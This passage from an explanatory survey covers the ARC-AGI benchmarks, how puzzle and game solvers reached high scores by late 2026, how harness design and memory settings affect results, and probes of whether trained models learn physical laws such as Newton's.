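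After the first pair, the rule might be "use the lower bar's colour", "always use blue" or "use the longest bar's colour". The second pair rules out all but the last. But "use the colour of the bar that covers the most columns" also fits all three pairs, since every bar in them is horizontal. For the new input, that rule gives green instead of blue. Most people would answer blue, because they think of length as independent of direction. As with "grue" and "green", the examples fit both rules, so the solver needs a prior like the puzzle writer's to choose the intended one.

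An answer counts only if the grid has the right size and every cell is correct, although solvers may submit two answers. The tasks use general concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each task has its own rule. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that these tasks are hard for machines because programmers cannot write the rules down in advance and two to six examples are too few for ordinary deep learning.

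ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but leaves out puzzles that a program could solve by brute force, trying one combination of simple operations after another. Its tasks usually combine two or more rules. For instance, in a harder version of the puzzle above, the square might be hollow whenever the input contains a grey dot, so the solver would have to discover both rules and apply them together.

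The developers also tested the new tasks on people. *ARC Prize 2025*, a technical report on that year's contest (2026), reports that between two and ten people tried each task, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the evaluation sets include only tasks that at least two of them solved. A human score of 100% therefore means that somebody solved each task, even if no one person solved them all. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average person got 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

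### Public tasks and hidden tasks

*Navigating ARC-AGI* describes the four sets of tasks in ARC-AGI-2. About 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks are public, along with their answers. The leaderboard scores, including those of commercial models, come from another 120 "semi-private" tasks. The last 120 are fully private, and the annual ARC Prize contest uses them for its final ranking. Entries run without internet access on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

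The public evaluation set is easy to confuse with Kaggle's public leaderboard, but anyone can download the answers to the evaluation set, while the leaderboard uses hidden puzzles. The leaderboard still allows some selection, because teams see their scores and can submit again. ARC Prize (2024) counted 17,789 entries that year, and each reported score reveals a little about the hidden tasks. The private set gives the cleanest result because teams learn their scores on it only after the contest ends.

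### From near zero to 91%

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. According to Chollet, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Specialised systems did better, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had trained it on part of the public training set. The version OpenAI later released was a different model and scored lower.

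ARC-AGI-2 came out three months later, and every system again scored at the bottom of the scale. The table combines early results from *ARC-AGI-2* with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| System | Results from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, winner of a 2020 contest | May 2025 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest | May 2025 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% |
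| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

*ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as noise, so the differences among the first three systems on the newer test are not meaningful. ARC-AGI-1 is no longer useful for comparing high scores, because ten entries in ARC Prize's table all score 98.5%.

Contest entries lagged behind the commercial models because they must run on limited hardware. NVARC, a system from an NVIDIA team, won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in the results released on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85%, the grand prize target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. With 120 tasks, chance typically moves a score of 24% by about four points and a score of 91% by less than three, so luck cannot explain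 the rise.

### Writing a program and testing it

Many of the strongest solvers have a language model write a program for the rule. This works because the solver can run each program on the example inputs and discard it if the outputs are wrong. If the model writes a correct program 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. However, a program for "the bar that covers the most columns" would pass this check and still give the wrong answer.

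In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of programs per task and reached 50% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, ten times what GPT-4o scored on its own on the hidden tasks. In later solvers, the model also revises its failed attempts. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes such a system from the company Poetiq, which runs its code, fixes the errors and combines several independent runs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a solver using Grok 4 that described rules in English instead of code. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 77.1% and 26.0% for a solver that wrote programs.

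*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry of this type, built on an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the hidden tasks of the public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors.

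Much of the work went into making the model fit on that hardware. Frieder removed parts of the network, stored many of the remaining parameters with only three bits each, and trained a small helper model to speed up text generation. One version also used parameters improved by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices combined.

### Small networks trained on the puzzles

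Other solvers are trained without ordinary text. Vakde's essay *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that started with random parameters and took an hour and a half to train on one gaming graphics card. It trained on about a thousand public puzzles and the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes an earlier version that scored 27.5% and cost two dollars to train.

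Learning from the test puzzles' examples is a form of test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on the examples it receives during the test. The contest allows this, and it can raise a model's score more than all its earlier training. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by N8python, reports that a network with 50 million parameters improved from 0.75% to 9% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks as its earlier training grew from 100 million to 3 billion tokens. The network reached 47.75% with test-time training, although that score also reflects two answers per puzzle and a choice among 128 candidates.

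The Tiny Recursive Model, another small system from 2025, repeatedly passes its draft answer through the same small network. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, also a small system from 2025, trains a new network on each puzzle separately, with no other data, and scored about 20% and 4%. The difference between 20% and 45% on ARC-AGI-1 roughly measures how much a network can gain from seeing many puzzles instead of one.

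Vakde found the same difference within one model design, whose score fell from 44% to 20% when it trained on each task separately. More than half of its success therefore came from something the puzzles have in common, much as the patients in the simulation by Tenenbaum and colleagues together showed how diseases and symptoms are related.

By late 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. NVARC, which started from a pre-trained language model, scored well below that at 24.03%, although the two scores come from different hidden tasks. Knowledge of language evidently isn't necessary for a substantial part of the benchmark. Faisal does not say how many puzzles the model trained on, and the meaning of the score depends heavily on that number.

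### Search without a neural network

Case and Danger tested how well a solver could do without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for rules made of hand-written operations and prefers those that compress the examples best, penalising each rule for its length and for every cell it gets wrong. It keeps a population of candidate rules and repeatedly modifies the better ones, while other routines detect familiar patterns such as objects and symmetry and propose what to try next.

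AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 out of 120, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Case and Danger compare this with the best contest scores of 2025, but those scores came from the private set, whereas a developer can study the public tasks before choosing which operations to include. Their result on hidden tasks, 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard, is for AlexNot combined with NVARC.

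AlexNot needs no training examples because its developers supplied the concepts, which would count as priors in Chollet's ratio. Still, a few hand-written concepts and a preference for short descriptions were enough to solve some tasks that nearly every language model had failed a year and a half earlier.

| Solver | What it had before the test | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frieder's entry | Large pre-trained language model | ARC-AGI-2, hidden (leaderboard) | 87.22% |
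| 76-million-parameter model | No pre-trained model | ARC-AGI-2, hidden (leaderboard) | 35.69% |
| NVARC | Pre-trained language model and synthetic puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, hidden (private) | 24.03% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written concepts | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% |
| Vakde's model | About 1,000 puzzles | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% |

### How much synthetic puzzles explain

A thousand public puzzles is a small training set for deep learning, so many teams generate more. The simplest generators produce new grids that follow the rules of existing puzzles. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes a vision model, VARC, that trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from such a generator, while the Tiny Recursive Model used no such examples. Comparing only their scores would therefore be a misleading way to judge which design learns better.

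More ambitious generators invent new rules. NVIDIA attributes NVARC's victory to synthetic puzzles, test-time training and careful engineering. Large reasoning models were too slow for the contest's time limit, so the team used them beforehand to create puzzles, then trained a smaller model on them.

Training on synthetic puzzles weakens the claim that hidden tasks are new to a system. Suppose the hidden tasks draw on 200 basic concepts and a generator covers 190 of them in many combinations. The system has never seen the hidden puzzles, but most of them resemble its training data. A high score then shows that it generalises to new combinations of familiar concepts, which is a weaker ability than working out an unfamiliar concept from three examples.

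Vakde argues that the scores of large language models depend mainly on this kind of preparation. Base models stayed below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 while reasoning models improved, so the gains must have come from later training. Vakde adds that if training on ARC-AGI-1 had taught models to reason in general, their scores should not have collapsed on ARC-AGI-2.

o3's score fell partly because the tasks were harder, since people did worse on the second version too. But the average person's score fell by about a fifth, from 76% to 60%, while o3's fell by 94%. Part of o3's ability was evidently specific to the earlier test, or at least to rules simple enough for that test. Vakde's other point is less conclusive, because later training also teaches models to check their work and try several hypotheses, which would help with any puzzle.

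There is direct evidence that commercial models have seen ARC puzzles. ARC tasks reach a language model as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* describes a Gemini model that matched the digits to the right colours in its reasoning, although its input mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but doesn't show that it knew the hidden answers.

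ARC-AGI-3, a newer format that uses unfamiliar games, gives a rough idea of how far the skill carries over. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Games also require exploration and memory, so the difference doesn't prove that the model's skill with grids was shallow. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had predicted this kind of trouble. It argued that ARC tasks share a narrow structure, in which the solver receives all the information at once and looks for the simplest rule with a single correct answer. A system can exploit that structure without exploring.

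Better starting models probably explain much of the rise in the contest's scores from 24% to 91% in a year. The open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% in August 2026 without a specialised solver, well above the previous year's winner. The best entries added program-writing, test-time training or other engineering to their starting models. These results don't show how much of the starting model's improvement came from synthetic puzzles, because the comparison doesn't include its developers' training data. To find out, someone would have to train copies of one model on different numbers of synthetic puzzles and plot their scores on hidden tasks.

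### What a lower score can reveal

A score of 44% from Vakde's model is in some ways more informative about learning than 98.5% from a commercial one. The small model learned only from a list of puzzles that anyone can inspect, so it can't have picked up the answers from trillions of tokens of web text. Each run costs 67 cents, so researchers can also remove one part at a time and see what changes.

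Vakde's own tests of this kind show that the score depends heavily on how the input is represented. The model normally receives each cell's position as separate coordinates for the row, the column and the grid. When it received only a single running position, its score fell to 24%. The score also fell to 24% without the extra input that identifies which puzzle a grid belongs to. Vakde also questions whether recursion explains the Tiny Recursive Model's success, since an ordinary transformer scored about the same without it.

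Small models also have priors. Vakde's model trained on versions of each puzzle with the colours exchanged or the grid rotated or reflected. With nine colours besides black and eight orientations, one puzzle can have up to 9! × 8, or about 2.9 million, versions. These contain no new observations, but training on them builds in the assumption that a rule should not depend on particular colours or directions. Vakde would like to remove them. He also claims that the training puzzles contain every concept the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation requires, so the model's 44% score measures how well it recombines concepts rather than how well it discovers them.

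Omniglot's original test can rule out an advantage from more relevant earlier data if the learners study only the same background drawings, in the same form. ARC's private tasks can rule out contamination and most selection, but not preparation on similar puzzles, unless the model was trained from scratch on a published list. The contest limits computation during the test to about $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, but does not limit computation for training beforehand. A better harness can also raise a score within the limit.

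## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

In ARC's grid puzzles, the solver receives all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games with no stated rules or goals, and the player has to gather the evidence by playing. The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game, so the benchmark measures test-time sample efficiency.

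### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn it presses a key, selects a cell or undoes its last action. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model learns little more from the official prompt than that it is playing a game and should try to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go".

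Suppose the first level of a game shows a grey square, a purple block and a purple outline. The player tries the keys, finds that they move the grey square, and infers that the square can push the block but cannot pass through walls. The player must also guess the goal, and might try pushing the block into the outline because the colours match. Doing so ends the level. The second level has an orange outline and a tile that turns the block orange, so the player must discover what the tile does and plan a route across it. *ARC-AGI-3* calls these four abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

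The first win leaves some doubt about the goal, because the block filled the outline and the grey square ended up in a particular cell, and either event could have ended the level. A player can test this, for example by moving the grey square next to the new outline without the block, whereas a solver of static puzzles has only its prior to go on.

The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers aimed for levels that random play solves at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they tolerate lucky wins on the first level. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

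### From actions to a score

For each level, ARC Prize compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%. This cannot happen on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions. A model there therefore earns at least 4% for a level it completes and nothing for one it doesn't.

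Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. The table shows an imaginary agent's progress through such a game.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% | 5 |

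The weighted average is 4.75/15, or 32%, although the agent finished four levels and never took more than twice as many actions as the baseline. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here, so an agent cannot make up for an unfinished level by using very few actions on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The designers squared the ratio because an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would otherwise score 50%, which they thought too generous. But squaring also makes a threefold gain in efficiency look like a ninefold gain. An agent that finishes every level with three times as many actions as a person scores 11%, while one that matches people scores 100%.

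According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the scoring baseline for each level was originally the second-best player and is now the median player. ARC Prize changed it because in at least one level, an early choice that players could not judge in advance might rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky run could set the standard for everyone. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one could still score below 100% overall. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The technical report's text gives the new maximum as 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring, which allows 132%.

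### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. As with ARC-AGI-2, the figure is not an average person's score.

The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who saw each game only once. Results varied widely across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved another, bp35. Overall, people solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester would score 48% on these games. The hidden games are harder than the public ones for both people and machines.

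The median also includes only people who completed the level. On the last level of bp35, the standard therefore comes from two people and excludes the twelve who never finished. momom2, an online commenter, compares this design to "p-hacking", choosing an analysis to get the desired result, and objects that it guarantees high human scores while penalising anything below them. The criticism is fair when applied to the slogan "humans 100%, AI below 1%", which compares the best of a group of people with single models. The average tester's estimated 48% was still far above any model's score in March.

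Many of the testers who failed a game evidently gave up, since the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and they had about twenty minutes for each game. Their failures therefore don't show that the games were beyond them.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows later scores. The scores are for the hidden, semi-private games.

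| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | September | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

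The Opus 5 scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's summary table, which lists one score per model without the harness used. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra needed the provider's harness to reach 100%.

A score of 100% means the model finished the games in about as many actions as the baseline, or fewer. At its highest reasoning setting, with the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that models able to solve the games would still need much more exploration than people.

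The comparison favours the model in some ways. Testers earned five dollars for each game they solved, however many actions they took, so they had little reason to think long before pressing a key. The model also receives each frame as text, which gives it exact positions that people have to judge by eye.

Models with similar scores on ARC's grid puzzles can score very differently on these games. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If the two models used different harnesses, that could account for some of the difference.

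Smaller systems have improved too. The winner of a preview competition in summer 2025 scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen to guide a search, which tried as many actions as possible in the hope of winning. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. Frieder's entry, which ran an open language model for nine hours on one graphics processor, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then write the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses to files. The system does not train on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in those files and in the model's input.

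### What the model remembers between moves

A language model has no memory of its own between moves. At each turn, the harness sends it a text with the current frame and some record of the game so far. This text is the model's only information about the game.

OpenAI looked into this in July 2026, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but could hardly play simple puzzle games. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 frames.

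OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI did not publish the effect of each setting separately.

ARC Prize has since reported results from two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The other, called the provider adapter, uses the model provider's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting conversations.

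| Model and games | Private reasoning deleted | Private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Keeping the reasoning helped both models a lot, but it cannot by itself explain GPT-6 Astra's result, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in two months.

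Whether the model could keep its reasoning affected its score more than how much it reasoned. With the provider adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including none. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. It did better there with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness preserves.

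The adapter scored higher without using more computation. Its run scored 99.9% and cost $18,817, while the standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

### Is memory part of the learner?

Astra's score is 63% or 100%, depending on whether its retained reasoning counts as part of the learner or as outside help. ARC Prize's human testers could remember why they made their last move. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way. The two settings also contain no information about the games. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings that are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as testers state the settings and the cost.

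On the other side, ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. A shared harness also makes it easier to compare companies. Each provider's features may work differently, which Chollet concedes creates a problem of parity. The retained reasoning is also hidden, so outsiders can't check what the model carried from one turn to the next.

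The adapter seems the fairer test of how few observations a system needs, because a learner that loses its conclusions after every move is being tested partly on how well it can reconstruct them. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with each other and for testing how well a model can summarise what it has learned.

When engineers design a harness around the benchmark, however, part of the skill behind a score may be theirs. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness had evidently supplied a strategy that suited the first game. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps self-reported results from specialised harnesses on a separate leaderboard.

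Some general methods are harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a model write and test a program of each game's rules, as WorldCoder did, and plan by running it. On the public games, their harness scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with two Claude models. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, has the model grade each remembered rule from an untested guess to a repeatedly confirmed fact. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

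These three methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and give it habits that scientists also use, such as testing a hypothesis before relying on it. They count as outside help if the question is what the model would do unprompted, but the model and its harness together are the learner when we ask whether machines can learn unfamiliar rules from few observations.

### Compact notes and theories

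With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand. In the game s5i5, which has coloured parts that rotate and change length, it numbered the colours and recorded each part's direction and length. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed three changes to two parts. The model also noted which cell to select for each operation. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it put games into algebraic notation and worked out its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

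In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Most of the quoted lines from these notes are not theories. A list of lengths and positions describes one moment in the game, and a plan describes what to do next. The lines closest to a theory describe what stays the same from level to level, such as what selecting a certain cell does to a part. The program for the patrols is a better example because it predicts frames that the model has not yet seen.

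The scores are stronger evidence than the notes. Later levels have new layouts and combine earlier rules, so a player who had only memorised successful moves would have to start again on each one. Random play almost never wins these levels, and a long search would use too many actions. Astra finished them faster than the median person, so it must have predicted the results of its actions quite well. It probably had a correct model of most games, whether or not it wrote that model down.

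Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed the notes as vindication. But as he also says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), nobody yet knows how robust this ability is. One test would be to change a rule mid-game and see how soon the model adjusts. Another would be to put an error into its notes. If it kept playing well despite the error, the notes would be a by-product of its reasoning rather than the theory it uses to play.

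In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a test by the software company Agno, the weaker model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored up to 96.42 on the public games using manuals written by GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 96.15 when it started without manuals. This suggests that the manuals contained most of what a player needs to know about the games. How strongly the result supports the claim that models form theories depends on whether the manuals describe general rules or the solutions to particular levels.

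### Other tests with new games

AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses newly made games to test a learner's model of the world more directly. The learner first explores a small grid world with no goal or reward. It then faces a separate task, which may be to predict a hidden part of the screen, reach a stated goal or notice that a rule has changed. A learner cannot prepare for these tasks by finding a single winning sequence of moves, so success is better evidence of a theory than finishing a level is. People outperformed all three leading models the researchers tested.

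AI GameStore, from Ying and colleagues in early 2026, uses language models to build simplified versions of popular commercial games. These games are more varied than ARC-AGI-3's abstract games but less novel, because both people and models have more relevant experience of familiar genres. Some also require quick responses. On most of the first hundred games, the best of seven models scored less than a tenth of the human average. Both sets of results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

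### What the count of actions leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes in the game. Astra may need half as many actions as a person, but the count excludes Astra's training data, so it doesn't measure sample efficiency during training.

Thinking also doesn't count against the score. A model can consider thousands of possible moves, or simulate them in a program, before it makes one in the game. This is a legitimate way to use fewer observations, but it can be expensive. If the semi-private set has 55 games, as the technical report states, Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt, plus the bonus for solving a game.

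The games are also simpler than most of the world in ways that make quick learning possible. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a single trial can establish what a switch does. If the switch worked only seven times in ten, a player would need many trials to tell a faulty switch from a wrong theory. Every level also has a fixed condition for winning. Scientists usually have neither advantage, and must also decide which questions are worth asking.

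Because the semi-private games are hidden, the benchmark can rule out memorised solutions, apart from a small risk of leaks when ARC Prize sends the games to companies' models. A company could still have trained its model on thousands of similar games, so a higher score may reflect more relevant training data. The standard harness removes differences in outside software between models, although a company may run its own tools behind its interface. A higher score on any version of the test could also come from extra computation, because neither reasoning nor simulation counts as an action.

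## Testing whether a model has learned the underlying law

A player that wins an unfamiliar game efficiently has probably worked out its rules, but its score doesn't show which ones. Researchers can test this more directly if they know the true law and control all of the training data. Several groups have used planetary orbits because two historical theories predict the same positions but differ in what else they can explain.

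### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He also found that T² = a³, where T is the planet's year in Earth years and a is its average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. Isaac Newton later explained both patterns by a force between any two bodies:

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a planet much lighter than its star, Newton's law gives T² = a³/M, where M is the star's mass in multiples of the Sun's.

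Kepler's rule and Newton's law both give a year of 11.9 Earth years for Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. For a planet at the Earth's distance from a star twice as heavy as the Sun, Kepler's rule gives 1 Earth year and Newton's law gives 0.71. Newton's law also covers a falling apple and the pull of one planet on another, which Kepler's rules leave out. A model trained on positions could therefore forecast orbits almost perfectly without having learned anything like a law of gravity.

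### Which rule does a trained model fall back on?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model had gone beyond describing orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the law behind them, as Newton did. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stopped moving.

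Vafa and colleagues based their main test on the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learner must favour some rules over others. Teaching a trained model new tasks from very few examples can show which rules it favours. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the correct answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' answers for new orbits.

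If the model uses the Newtonian state, every copy should give similar answers for two orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different answers for orbits in different states. The transformer's answers often differed for orbits in similar states and agreed for orbits in different states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the gravitational force. To find out what rule its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. On five samples of predictions, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three omitted distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the nearest known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions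 in all five samples, so the data were good enough to reveal the law.

The five formulas are evidence that the predictions followed no single simple law. They do not show that the model contained five laws of gravity, because when no short formula fits a set of predictions, the search returns one that depends on chance features of the sample.

A second domain, the board game Othello, suggests how a model can predict so well without the full theory. Models trained on the moves of Othello games almost always predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal. The model had been trained only to predict moves, so it could ignore any detail of the board that didn't affect which moves were legal. This training still helped with judging whether black or white had more pieces. After fine-tuning, a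 transformer first trained on moves got this right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models had surely read Newton's law many times, yet most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. Evidently, a model can be able to state a law and still fail to recognise when it applies. The test is weak evidence about current systems, because it covered only five solar systems and the models are now several generations old.

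### Does the test destroy what it measures?

Fine-tuning a model to test what it has learned may erase that knowledge. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this happened in the orbit experiment. They left the trained model unchanged and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict a physical quantity. In tests outside the range of the training data, this kind of readout recovered the inverse-square pattern, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

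Their analysis of the fine-tuned network suggests why. During fine-tuning, the deeper layers discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas Vafa and colleagues obtained, three of which contained only a mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of a supernova, the original network predicted the next state poorly, and the linear readout recovered little physics from it. Full fine-tuning still reduced the average error in the energy to 18%, because the network could learn the energy during the test.

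A successful readout is weaker evidence of a theory than it may seem. To forecast a planet's next position, a model has to represent the change in the planet's velocity, which by Newton's laws is proportional to the force. The force can therefore be read from almost any model that forecasts orbits well, even one that uses this information only for orbits. A readout shows that the information is present, while the probe of Vafa and colleagues tests whether the model uses it when learning something new. Only the probe provides evidence about whether a theory helps a model learn from few examples, but a model may fail it partly because of the fine-tuning method.

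### How training choices change the theory

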